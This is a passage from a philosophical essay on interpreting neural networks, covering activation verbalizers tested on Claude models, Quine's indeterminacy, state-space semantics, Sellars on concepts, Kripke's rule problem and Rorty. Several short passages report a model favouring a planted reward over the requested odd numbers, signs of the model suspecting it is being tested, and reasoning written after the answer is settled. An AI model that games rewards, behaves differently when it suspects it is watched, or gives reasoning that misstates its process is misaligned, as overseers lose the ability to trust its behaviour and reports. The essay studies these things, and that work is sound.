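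The texts contain whole phrases and sentences, so they are closer to Chalmers's thought logs than a list of active features would be. They can also suggest things researchers would not have thought to look for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as though the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

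### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

If a text correctly describes an activation, editing the text should show how to change the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model had written the second.

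The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They passed the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they scaled up the difference enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on this model, but it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, in a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

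An edit that inserts the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model answered with even numbers. They then edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers were penalised. The resulting change to the activation made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change did. This is better evidence that the text described something about the reward, though the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the setup and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

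The texts also contain many invented claims, which researchers call confabulations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a text that quotes "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contained nothing like it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the prompt and found that broad themes were right more often than details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer might name a particular source that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several points in a passage were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims did not fall much during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

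Part of the reason may be that an activation can be less specific than a sentence. Suppose an activation encodes that a passage is about a king of a certain dynasty, but not which king. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed summaries may add a name. Even if the passage is about that king, the name is wrong as a description of the activation.

We can check the verbalizer's claims about the prompt by reading the prompt, but we can't check its claims about what the model suspects or intends this way. The most important example is the suspicion of being tested. According to Anthropic, the verbalizer's texts showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and on less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, and the signs became less frequent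 or stayed the same on all eleven tests.

These results fit the reading "I am being tested", but they also fit "this looks like an exam question", since realistic questions look less like exam questions. The distinction matters because a model could recognise the format of an exam without adjusting its behaviour to impress an examiner. A further experiment favours the first reading. The researchers computed the difference in activations between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a similar prompt that did not. Adding this difference to the model's activations made signs of suspicion more frequent, and subtracting it made them less frequent. The format of the questions stayed the same, so it is harder to explain these changes by format.

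### Whether the round trip allows only one translation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation" to the activation's content. The objective rewards any code that the reconstructor can read. Let π be a rule that replaces each text with another, never giving two texts the same replacement. If the verbalizer applies π to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes π before reading, then

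R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

and the error is exactly the same as before. For example, π might swap "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. The verbalizer would write "mouse" whenever it now writes "rabbit", the reconstructor would take "mouse" to mean "rabbit", and the round trip would succeed equally often. This has the same form as Quine's proxy functions, although the comparison is not one that the researchers make.

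In early experiments without the model-written summaries, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the variance explained continued to rise. The verbalizers' starting point and a training penalty for straying too far from it keep the texts in ordinary English.

But other evidence counts against a secret code. The researchers had the verbalizer's texts paraphrased or translated into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. If "mouse" were a code word for "rabbit", the French translation would have contained *souris* (French for "mouse"), and the reconstructor would have had to treat that as a code word too, which it had no reason to learn. The rhyme experiment also counts against this code, because putting "mouse" into the text led the model to write "mouse" and not "rabbit".

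A successful round trip therefore does not single out one translation. Paraphrases and edits rule out many of the alternatives, but not the proxy functions that Quine considered most important. If "rabbit" in the verbalizer's text refers to the universe minus a rabbit, then so does "rabbit" in the paraphrase, *lapin* in the French translation and "rabbit" in the rhyme. The words stay the same under either interpretation, so no experiment of this kind could detect the difference. The same is true of a conversation between two people, so the limitation is not specific to this method.

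### Comparing networks without English

We can also compare two networks without describing either one in English. In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a brain state depends on its position in a space of possible states. The state for orange, for example, lies between the states for red and yellow. On this view, which he called state-space semantics, two people share a concept if it occupies the same position in each person's space.

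Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions are the same only relative to the same axes. If one person's brain has more neurons than another's, or uses them differently, we can't tell which axis in the first corresponds to which in the second. Matching axes by what they represent, such as brightness, would assume the sameness of content we are trying to explain.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered this objection in the late 1990s by comparing the distances between activations instead of their positions. Suppose one network has a single neuron, whose activation is 0 for red, 1 for orange and 3 for yellow. Another has two neurons, whose activations for the same colours are (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (3.6, 4.8).

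| Pair of colours | Distance in the one-neuron network | Distance in the two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 | 2 |
| Orange and yellow | 2 | 4 |
| Red and yellow | 3 | 6 |

The distances are perfectly correlated, although the networks share no axes. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours, with different numbers of neurons and different input encodings, and found that the distances between activations were often highly correlated across networks. Churchland took this as an answer to Fodor and Lepore.

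It does answer their objection about axes. But to use the measure, we must already know which states to compare, because it pairs the states that the two networks produce for the same colour. Even without this information, the distances in the table allow only one matching, because the gap between orange and yellow is twice the gap between red and orange. If the gaps were equal, we could reverse the order and match red in one network with yellow in the other. Any symmetrical structure allows more than one alignment. An open-source program called "gavagai" is designed to count the alignments that fit a pair of networks, but its counts have not been validated.

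Similar distances also don't show that two networks represent the same things. A network trained on musical notes could have states at the distances 1, 2 and 3 from one another, and it would match the colour networks perfectly.

Francisco Calvo Garzón drew a more sceptical conclusion from neural networks. In a 2000 paper, he used them to defend Quine against Gareth Evans's argument about new combinations of words. That argument works best if the mind has separate parts that correspond to names and predicates, and combines them according to rules. Calvo Garzón argued that a network might understand sentences through patterns spread over many neurons, without such parts. Its internal workings would then give us no reason to prefer the usual scheme of reference to a strange one.

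Researchers can investigate whether this is true of a given network. The experiment by Feng and colleagues on names and countries suggests that large language models have some of the structure Evans needed. Calvo Garzón's argument is therefore weaker for these models than for the small networks of his time.

### Shared geometry in large models

In a 2024 paper, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that large models converge on a shared representation of reality. They compared image models with language models using pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that an image model treated as most similar, and the ten other captions that a language model treated as most similar to the picture's caption. The score was the fraction of neighbours the two lists shared.

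Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. This is far above chance, since two random lists of ten from a thousand pictures would share about 1% of their entries, but it falls far short of a single shared representation of reality. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

After the correction for chance by Gröger and colleagues (2026), measures that compare the overall shape of two spaces mostly no longer show a trend towards convergence, but measures that compare which items are close neighbours still show agreement. The evidence now supports the more modest hypothesis that networks tend to represent the same things as most similar, but not necessarily to place unrelated things the same distance apart.

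A stronger result came from text embeddings, the single vectors that some models produce for a whole passage. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from one model's space into another's without seeing the same passage in both. They trained the translator to produce vectors that were hard to distinguish from real embeddings in the target space, to recover the original when translating there and back, and to roughly preserve the distances between passages. For the best pairs of models, the average cosine similarity between the translated and true embeddings reached 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In some cases the method correctly paired thousands of shuffled embeddings.

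This task is harder than radical translation in one respect, because Quine's linguist could see the rabbit when the speaker said "Gavagai", while this method had no shared situations to work from. If many incompatible alignments had fitted the two spaces equally well, the method could not have found the right one so often. The spaces must therefore be irregular enough to exclude most alternatives. However, the models had learned from similar kinds of text, so the method might not work on a network with very different training.

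Verbalizers may transfer between models too. In 2026 an independent researcher took 45 feature directions from Qwen2.5-7B and mapped them into the activation space of Gemma-3-27B. Unlike Jha and colleagues, the researcher fitted the map to both models' activations on the same sentences. Gemma's verbalizer then described the mapped directions. Its descriptions were more similar to those Qwen's own verbalizer gave for the same features than to descriptions of other features. But a feature about food and recipes became one about preparing mushrooms. The experiment was small and used only one pair of models, and the researcher measured similarity crudely, by comparing the descriptions' embeddings. The results suggest that a feature's general topic can survive translation into another model and then into English, though its details may not.

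### What an alignment leaves open

Quine's challenge to translation between networks concerns both which states of the two networks correspond and what those states represent. Shared geometry can help establish the correspondence. If only one alignment preserves the relations among thousands of states, we have good reason to accept it.

It doesn't help with the second, because we can reinterpret both networks together. Suppose an alignment g pairs each state a of one network with a state g(a) of the other, and both have the same content:

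c₁(a) = c₂(g(a))

If we now apply a proxy function f to the contents of both networks, then

f(c₁(a)) = f(c₂(g(a)))

and the paired states still have the same content as each other. Where we once said that both represent cats, we now say that both represent the universe minus a cat. The alignment is equally good either way.

The same reasoning applies to more plausible alternatives than the universe minus a cat. If two language models learned from the same text, a state in one may represent the facts about uranium, or only what people tend to write about uranium, and so may the matching state in the other. Their agreement doesn't favour either reading. Comparing two models with similar training is a little like Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a report in it is true.

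Agreement between a language model and an image model is better evidence, because photographs depend on the world in a different way from sentences. If both models treat cats as more similar to dogs than to teapots, the reason is probably something about cats, dogs and teapots, and not just the habits of writers. But cats also look more like dogs than like teapots, and people write about cats and dogs in more similar ways, so we cannot tell from this agreement whether a state in either network represents the animal, its appearance or the way people describe it.

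## Sellars on indication, rules and concepts

Probes, interventions and alignments show what a network's states reliably vary with and what effects they have. Wilfrid Sellars argued that having such states is not enough for having a concept, since even a thermometer has them. If a state must have conceptual content to represent something, the methods described so far cannot show by themselves that a direction represents the plural.

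### The myth of the given

Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), attacked the idea that knowledge rests on experiences that justify beliefs without depending on anything the person has learned. Sensing a patch of red would be an example. He called this idea the myth of the given. Philosophers who believed it tended to be drawn to three claims about sensing:

- Someone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inferring it, that the patch is red.
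- Nobody has to learn to sense. A newborn baby can do it.
- People have to learn to know facts of the form "this is red", because classifying things takes learning.

Any two of these rule out the third. For example, if sensing a red patch is already knowing that it is red, and babies can sense without learning to, then babies can classify things without learning to. Sellars gave up the claim that sensing is knowing. In his view, people need sensations to see that something is red, but a sensation is only an event with causes and effects and does not by itself justify a belief. Waterton (2019), in *Can Richard Rorty's Cultural Politics Deal with Epistemic Injustice?*, describes the mistake as confusing feeling a sensation with being conscious of kinds and likenesses.

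Sellars thought that reliability, like sensation, is not enough for knowledge. Suppose a woman says "This is green" whenever she looks at something green in ordinary light, and hardly ever otherwise. Other people can infer from her words that something green is there, and Sellars agreed that this gives her report a kind of authority. But he thought her report expresses knowledge only if she recognises this authority herself, so she must know that such reports are reliable and in what conditions. He imagined a shop assistant who has only ever seen neckties in daylight, and who calls a blue tie green when he first sees it under electric light. Once he learns how electric light changes the way colours look, he can look at the tie indoors and work out that it is blue.

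This seems to lead to a regress. To learn that her reports are reliable, the woman needs earlier observations, and those would need still earlier ones. Sellars replied that a child's first uses of "green" need not express knowledge at the time, as long as the child can later remember them and cite them as evidence. He concluded that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and not to describe it as a psychologist would.

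It is hard to believe that young children must know how reliable they are before they can see that grass is green, but the argument about concepts requires only that they can draw inferences from what they say. A parrot that says "red" when it sees red things has no concept of red if it infers nothing from the word. A child has the concept once she takes "It's red" to imply "It's coloured" and to exclude "It's green all over", and can give it as a reason for thinking that a strawberry is ripe.

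A researcher who uses a probe to read grammatical number from an activation knows that the activation is reliable because she has checked it against labelled sentences. She can cite it as evidence that a subject is plural, just as she can cite a thermometer as evidence that a room is warm. This doesn't show that the network itself has any such reasons. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can write "The verb should be 'bark' because the subject is plural". But the researcher would still have to show that the direction she is studying is connected to how the chatbot uses that sentence.

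### Meaning as classification

Sellars thought that the sentence "In German, 'rot' means red" classifies a word by its job. "Rot" does in German what "red" does in English. The sentence looks like "Cowley adjoins Oxford", which reports a relation between two places, but Sellars did not think it reports a relation between a word and a colour. He pointed out that "'Und' means and" has the same form, although there is no object for "und" to stand for. That sentence also classifies a word by its job, because "und" does in German what "and" does in English. German speakers must connect "rot" with red things for it to do its job, but that connection is only part of the job.

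In "Meaning as Functional Classification" (1974), Sellars described three kinds of moves people make with language. They move into language when they see a tomato and say "That's red", within it when they infer "It's coloured" from "It's red", and out of it when they say "I'll stop at the red light" and then stop. Words are like chess pieces in this respect, because a piece is a bishop by virtue of how players may move it, whatever its shape or material.

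Sellars did not apply this account to neural networks, but if "This direction means plural" works like "'Rot' means red", it is true only if the direction does in the network what the word "plural" does in English. People mostly use that word to talk about grammar. They infer "It isn't singular" from "It's plural", and they use it to explain to a pupil why "the dogs barks" is wrong. A direction that only makes "bark" more likely than "barks" does none of this. It works more like the "s" in "dogs", or like the habit that lets a four-year-old say "the dogs bark" years before she hears the word "plural". It would be more accurate to say that the direction marks subjects as plural than that it means plural.

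Jobs can also be more or less alike. A direction might do most of what the word "coffee" does but play no part in a few of the usual inferences, and there may then be no fact about whether it means coffee. This indeterminacy is fairly harmless because it comes from the vagueness of "the same job". Researchers could still describe exactly what the direction does.

Functional classification also helps to explain why interpretability researchers are right to ignore the possibility that a network represents the universe minus a cat rather than a cat. Quine's proxy functions change which objects the words of a language stand for, but not how its speakers use any of the words. If "gavagai" means rabbit because speakers use it as we use "rabbit", then to say what it means is not to describe a relation between the word and objects, so the proxy functions don't affect the claim. A follower of Quine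 could still translate "gavagai" as "the universe minus a rabbit" and adjust the other translations to fit. But the role of that phrase depends on the roles of "universe" and "minus", and "gavagai" has no such parts.

### The regress of rules

A chess player can move a bishop wrongly, and a speaker can wrongly infer "It's green" from "It's red". If a network's states have functions of this kind, they must be able to perform them incorrectly, and it is natural to think that rules determine when they do.

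Sellars distinguished following a rule from behaving regularly. Thunder regularly comes after lightning, but it follows no rule. Someone who follows the rule "Say 'green' when you see something green" acts on her belief that the thing is green. She needs the concept of green before she can follow the rule, so the rule cannot explain how she got the concept.

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars described a more general regress. Suppose that speaking a language consists of obeying its rules. To obey them, a learner must understand the language they are stated in. But to speak that language, she must obey its rules too, which are stated in a further language, and so on.

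His solution was that behaviour can fit a pattern because of the pattern, even when those behaving this way do not have it in mind. Bees dance as they do because such dances helped earlier bees to survive, but no bee intends the dance as a whole. Similarly, parents train children in patterns of speech that only the parents understand at first. As Sellars wrote in 1956, "not all ought is ought to do". Children ought to call grass green, and this is a goal for their parents before the children can aim at it themselves.

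Training a neural network is more like this than like lightning and thunder, because training keeps the weights whose outputs fit the pattern. But Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises doubt about whether such a history determines a definite rule. In his example, someone has only ever added numbers below 57. By "plus" she may have meant addition, or she may have meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both rules, but when asked for "68 plus 57", she should answer 125 if she meant addition and 5 if she meant quus.

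She might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps of stones together, but "count" could have an equally strange meaning. Kripke argued that her dispositions do not settle which function she means either. She has no dispositions for numbers too long to read, and she is disposed to make mistakes with some of the others. If we take her to mean whatever function fits all her dispositions, she never makes a mistake. The same problem arose for the frog whose state means "fly or bee".

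### A network that adds

Small networks that do arithmetic are a good place to test this problem, because researchers can check the answer to every question and trace the whole method. In their 2023 paper *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that they had trained on modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and should output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 60 and 57, the sum is 117, so the answer is 4.

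Nanda and colleagues found that the network really does use something like clocks. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, for five different whole-number values of k. It then combines the positions of the two inputs using the rule

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the corresponding rule for sines, which together give the position of the sum. Each possible answer c receives a score of roughly

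Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every cosine in this total reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On any one circle, some wrong answers score almost as well, but these differ from circle to circle, so the total separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights can lead it to learn another method, which averages the two positions instead of multiplying sines and cosines. Researchers can tell which method a network uses by examining its internals.

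The network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so we can check its answer to every one. But suppose a second rule agrees with modular addition for numbers up to 112 and gives 5 if either number is larger. The network cannot take numbers above 112 as input, so its answers fit this rule too. The circles contain no separate step that checks for large numbers, but a network that followed the second rule would never need one. There is probably no further fact about which of the two rules the network follows. We lose nothing by accepting this, because the rules differ only for inputs the network cannot take.

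It is also unclear what makes the network's states represent particular numbers. If we multiply the number assigned to each state by 14 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 14 + 28 = 42, and all 12,769 answers are still right. Any other multiplier from 2 to 112 also works. The circles don't help us choose, since the network places the number 1 k marks from zero, with a different k on each circle. This reassignment is an example of Quine's proxy functions in a real network. The network's symbol "1" represents one rather than fourteen because of how the researchers use it.

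The hardest question is what counts as a mistake by the network. Nanda and colleagues trained it on about 30% of the questions, or roughly 3,800. It first memorised those answers and only much later began to get the others right. They found that the circles developed gradually between these two stages, and that training then removed the memorised answers. Suppose that halfway through, the network answers 5 to 60 + 57, a question it was not trained on. This is a mistake if the network is adding, but not if it is following a rule that lists the answers it actually gives.

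A researcher might reply that the circles favoured 4 and that traces of memorised answers interfered. This may correctly explain what caused the output, but it makes 5 a mistake only if we already regard the circles as the network's proper method and the memorised answers as interference. Kripke similarly argued that whether a calculating machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to do. Here the standard comes from the researchers' table of sums, just as in Harding's tests it came from the task the researcher stipulated.

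### Roles, pictures and selection

Sellars's arguments threaten the claim that directions represent things, but only if three further assumptions are true: a network's states have no roles resembling inference, no norms apply to those states, and representation requires concepts.

The assumption about inference is the easiest to challenge. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026), a philosophical account of what kind of system language models are, cites research by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model planned ahead when writing poetry and reasoned backwards from goals. It also completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by way of an internal state for Texas. When the researchers replaced that internal state with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An internal state that merely detected the word "Dallas" would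 not be connected to other internal states in this way.

But these transitions are so far only regularities. If the model had gone from Texas to Houston, we would need a further reason to call this wrong and not just unusual. The reasons a model writes down may not provide one. Kelly cites evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer internally before writing out the reasoning that supposedly leads to it.

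Sellars rejected the assumption that representation requires concepts. Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, explain that he denied that meaning relates the mind to the world but thought that another relation, which he called picturing, does. A sentence has a role in a language, but it is also a series of sounds or marks with causes and effects, and as a physical thing it can picture the world much as a map does.

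In 1960 Sellars imagined a robot that scans its surroundings, records its findings on a tape and uses the tape to get around. If the tape contains several records of lightning followed by thunder, and none of lightning followed by quiet, the robot prints the generalisation that thunder always follows lightning. It cancels the generalisation if it finds a counterexample. *In Defense of Picturing* (Sachs 2018) interprets Sellars as describing how animals represent their surroundings without language.

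Koons and Sachs stress that marks can be matched with things in indefinitely many ways if we consider only the marks and the things. According to Sellars, the tape pictures the robot's surroundings because of how the rest of the machine adds to it, scans it and responds to it. Millière and Buckner similarly require that a system exploit a correspondence. So researchers can't tell what an activation in a neural network pictures without studying how earlier layers produce it and what later layers do with it.

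Picturing also suggests that a direction need not be a separate sign. Sellars thought that a language could do without predicates, and the philosopher James O'Shea illustrates this with Jumblese, an imaginary language in which the style of a name replaces the predicate. Writing a name in bold represents the thing as blue, and capitalising it represents the thing as triangular, but bold type is not itself a name for blue. The plural direction in the toy layer could work in the same way, more like a style of writing "dog" than a separate sign for plurality. If so, the direction does not refer to anything determinate by itself, though the whole activation may still represent something determinate.

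Sellars (1981), in *Mental events*, extended these ideas to what he called animal representational systems. Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellars' Theorie mentaler Repräsentation*, traces the idea of a representational system to Sellars's *Naturalism and Ontology*, where Sellars meant it to explain in naturalistic terms how minds relate to reality. O'Shea explains that Sellars distinguished "Aristotelian" systems, which contain logical operators such as "not" and "all", from "Humean" systems, which do not. A dog with a Humean system could expect thunder when it sees lightning without representing any general rule about them. Koons and Sachs add that only the environment corrects such expectations, whereas people also correct one another by talking.

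Language models don't clearly belong to either group. The step from Dallas to Texas looks Humean, but the same models use "not" and "all" fluently in their outputs. Training corrects them with text, so their environment consists largely of what people say. This makes it hard to tell what they picture, because Sellars held that the objects in a picture must cause the picture, and words are the most direct causes of a language model's states.

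If picturing is a kind of representation, then a direction can represent something without being a concept. It is less clear that picturing explains mistakes. Sellars compared pictures to maps, which can be more or less adequate. But he added, in a passage that Sachs quotes, that when we think of pictures as correct or incorrect, we treat the regularities behind them as subject to rules of criticism. A robot could have a picture without having any such rules, in which case we would be the ones judging the picture correct or incorrect.

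Teleosemanticists would challenge the assumption that no norms apply to a network's states, because they derive norms from selection. Sellars's example of the bees suggests that he would have had some sympathy with them. But selection does not fully answer Kripke. Training rewarded the adding network for its answers to about 3,800 questions, so two rules that agreed on those and disagreed on the other 8,900 or so would have earned the same reward. Training also penalised large weights, which probably favoured the circles, since a single mechanism with small weights can answer every question. This explains why the network came to add, but needing smaller weights does not make a mechanism's answer of 4 correct for a question that was never part of training.

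People supply norms more directly for a chatbot. Raters approve some of its answers and reject others, much as Sellars thought a community encourages some ways of reporting colours and discourages others. However, these norms apply to the chatbot's sentences, so we can use them to judge that "the dogs barks" is wrong, but not to decide whether the error lies in an internal direction or in the layers that read it.

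### Whether representation needs evidence

*Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* (Kelly, 2026) argues against treating language models as knowers. The argument is close to Sellars's, but it starts from how training works. Training compresses a huge amount of text, and Kelly thinks that it keeps only what recurs, such as the usual form of a citation or the tone of an expert. It loses what happened only once, such as a scholar's reading of a particular article and her judgement of what it showed. In Kelly's example, a scholar who writes "Smith (2019)" has followed a path from the article to the claim that readers can retrace, whereas a model writes it because it is a likely continuation of the text.

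Larger models will be accurate more often, but Kelly argues that their claims still won't rest on evidence, because larger models produce claims by the same process as smaller ones. Their outputs would therefore lack the evidential relations that make a representation accountable.

Kelly is right that a plausible citation doesn't prove that the model drew on the source, but compression seems to be the wrong explanation. Many texts repeat the findings of a well-known article, and models can memorise some passages word for word, so a model can learn what a particular article showed. Kelly would say that this is only accuracy, but people also remember facts and forget their sources. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia couldn't say where they learned it. Scholars can recall the source and explain why it supports the claim, which models working from memory usually can't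 do. Sellars required roughly this ability of the woman who says "This is green", and compression doesn't rule it out.

Kelly also argues that when a model retrieves documents before it answers, any grounding comes from the retrieval component and not from the network that generates the text. This underestimates what the network does, because a search tool can find the right document and the network can still ignore it. If researchers change a figure in the document and the figure in the answer changes to match, the network has connected its claim to the source. The same thing happens on a smaller scale without a search tool. When a model writes "waves" after "The man with the children", its choice depends on the word "man" in that sentence as well as on its training data.

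Even if Kelly is right about outputs, a network's internal states could still have determinate content. Kelly accepts this, and describes the argument as compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that such states can be about things in the world. Someone who guesses that a coin has landed heads has no evidence, but her guess has definite content, and looking at the coin could show that she was wrong. Sellars would reply that she can make this guess only because she has the concepts of a coin and of heads, and that she has these concepts because she can give and ask for reasons on other occasions. If he is right, what matters is whether a language model has that general ability, which it could have even if it lacks evidence for particular outputs.

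## Rorty's case against explaining success by representation

Sellars thought that sentences play roles in giving reasons and also picture the world. Richard Rorty accepted the first claim and rejected the second. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he argued that we can justify what people say, and explain why it works, without claiming that thought or language accurately represents the world. This view, called antirepresentationalism, seems to threaten interpretability because researchers often explain a network's success by what its internal states represent.

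### From Quine and Sellars to social practice

Rorty attacked a picture of the mind that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* traces through both older and twentieth-century theories of knowledge. In this picture, the mind works on material from the senses and, when all goes well, produces thoughts that mirror reality. Philosophers claimed the job of checking whether thoughts do so, and for this they needed some representations that were beyond doubt. The two candidates were whatever the senses supply before any interpretation and analytic truths, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", which are supposed to be true by meaning alone.

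Sellars had attacked the first candidate as the myth of the given. Quine had attacked the second in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He found that every definition of "analytic" relied on a notion just as unclear, such as sameness of meaning. He also argued that we test our beliefs together, not one at a time. If a thermometer in boiling water reads 90°C, we can blame the thermometer, suppose we are high on a mountain, or in the last resort revise our theory of heat. With enough changes elsewhere, we could keep or give up any belief, so no class of truths is immune to revision in light of experience.

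Rorty thought that Quine and Sellars had each kept a distinction the other had refuted. Quine still separated the evidence of the senses from the theories we build on it, and Sellars still wrote as though philosophers could analyse concepts separately from facts. Rorty concluded that without either distinction, justification can rest only on what people accept from one another as reasons. Waterton calls this a social-practice theory of language.

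Suppose a chemist says a liquid is acidic, and gives as her reason that it turned litmus paper red. Other chemists accept this as a reason, though they might object that the paper was old. For Rorty, this is all there is to her being justified. We could add that her inner picture of the liquid matches the liquid, but we could check this only by doing more chemistry.

Rorty allowed that a well-justified belief, including one that chemists accept, may still be false. He took this as a warning that someone may yet come up with a better objection to it.

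### What Rorty said about psychology

In Chapter 5 of the book, Rorty asks whether psychologists should also stop talking about inner representations, and answers no. Some followers of Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle had accused psychologists of starting a regress. If a man recognises a dog by comparing what he sees with a stored image, then something in him must recognise that the two match, and that recognition needs explaining too. Rorty replied that psychologists may posit inner representations, much as physicists posit particles and programmers explain a computer's behaviour by its stored symbols. The regress is a problem only if the inner comparison is meant to justify the man in saying "That's a dog".

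One of Rorty's examples was Jerry Fodor's language of thought, a code in which the brain supposedly stores and processes information. Rorty held that this code had nothing to do with the view he was attacking, that the mind is a mirror of nature. Philosophers had asked whether all our ideas might misrepresent the world, because they took ideas to be the only things we know directly. Nobody knows the world by inspecting a code in the brain, so the same sceptical question does not arise about the code.

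Rorty accepted that inner representations can explain behaviour and denied only that they justify anything. He never discussed mechanistic interpretability, but most of its claims resemble those of the psychologists he discussed in chapter 5 of *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*. By that chapter's standards, a researcher may say that a direction in a network's activations carries information about grammatical number and that later layers use it. She would be wrong to add that the network is therefore justified in writing "bark" rather than "barks".

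Rorty remarked that nobody would have felt the need for psychology if physiology had been simpler. Researchers know every weight in a neural network, which is like having its complete physiology, but that physiology is far from simple. On this view, they talk about representations because they cannot follow billions of multiplications. Such talk is convenient, but it is still an open question whether it explains why the network succeeds.

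### The charge of empty explanation

In the introduction to *Objectivity, Relativism, and Truth* (1991), Rorty complained that nobody has a test for accurate representation apart from the success it is supposed to explain. We can set out the charge as follows:

1. "It works because it represents the world accurately" explains success only if we can specify accuracy apart from success.
2. We cannot.
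3. So the sentence only restates the success.

The first premise is plausible but slightly too strong. In Molière's joke, a medical student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to induce sleep. This explains very little, but it does place the cause in the opium rather than in the patient's expectations. Similarly, "The network succeeds because it represents the position" implies that the network did not just exploit some giveaway in the questions. That still explains little, and anyone who offers such an explanation should want more.

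A simple network can test the second premise. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of eight squares, numbered from left to right. The network reads the list of moves and says whether the robot has ended up in the left half or the right half. One unit inside the network seems to hold the number of the robot's square. Researchers can work out the true square from the moves, read the unit, and look at the answer. For 1,000 lists of moves they might find this:

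| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit matches the square | 891 | 9 |
| Unit does not match | 70 | 30 |

The network is right 99% of the time when the unit matches the robot's square and 70% of the time when it does not. If the unit holds 2 when the robot is on square 3, the network's answer is still right, because both squares are in the left half. In nine cases the unit was correct but the network answered wrongly, presumably because a later layer mishandled the unit's value. So we can specify the unit's accuracy without mentioning the network's success, and the second premise is false for this network.

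The explanation could also have been wrong, because the later layers might have ignored the unit. To check, the researchers could write the correct square into the unit in the 30 cases where both the unit and the answer were wrong, and see whether most of the answers become right.

A defender of Rorty could ask why the researchers took the unit to hold the robot's square. If they chose whichever reading made the unit right when the answer was right and wrong when the answer was wrong, the table would have 961 cases in one corner, 39 in the opposite corner and none in the other two. "Accurate" would then mean "followed by a right answer", and the explanation would be as empty as Rorty says. The reading of the number state as "plural, or singular with an attractor that trips this model up" has this fault. Researchers can avoid it by deciding what a state stands for from the inputs and activations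 before they look at the outputs.

Another reply concedes the point about the robot. The researchers compared the unit with the corridor as they describe it, in numbered squares, and nobody could compare it with the corridor as it is apart from any description. Rorty's second premise was about human knowledge as a whole, where it is much more plausible, because no researcher stands outside that knowledge with a separate record to check it against. The charge therefore doesn't affect ordinary claims about a network's internal states, but it does apply to the grander claim that large models succeed because they have captured reality as it is in itself.

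### Vocabularies and rival descriptions

In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989) Rorty compared vocabularies to tools. A vocabulary, such as that of Newtonian physics or Christian ethics, is a set of terms and the habits of using them. Rorty thought we should not ask which vocabulary fits the world best, just as we don't ask whether a hammer is truer than a screwdriver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conviction that any vocabulary is optional and can change already lay behind his 1979 attack on theories of knowledge.

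This doesn't make every description as good as every other. Once people have the vocabulary of chess, whether White is in check depends on the board. Similarly, the labels "coffee" and "words that start with 'coff'" belong to the same vocabulary, and the funeral sentence is evidence against "coffee". But if one researcher describes a model by its weights and another by its features, Rorty would not think the two descriptions compete. The weights let us reproduce an output exactly, while the features may help us find out why a model answers English questions in Russian.

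Rorty also rejected Quine's distinction between indeterminacy and underdetermination. Quine thought that rival translations differ from rival physical theories because all the physical facts together might leave the choice of translation open. Rydenfelt (2026), in *Remnants of Representationalism*, explains that Rorty saw the indeterminacy of translation as just another case of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several theories. In Rorty's view, Quine could treat the two differently only by giving the vocabulary of physics a special status. If Rorty was right, there is little point in asking whether a reading of a network is indeterminate or merely undecided by the evidence, because we would choose the more useful reading in either case.

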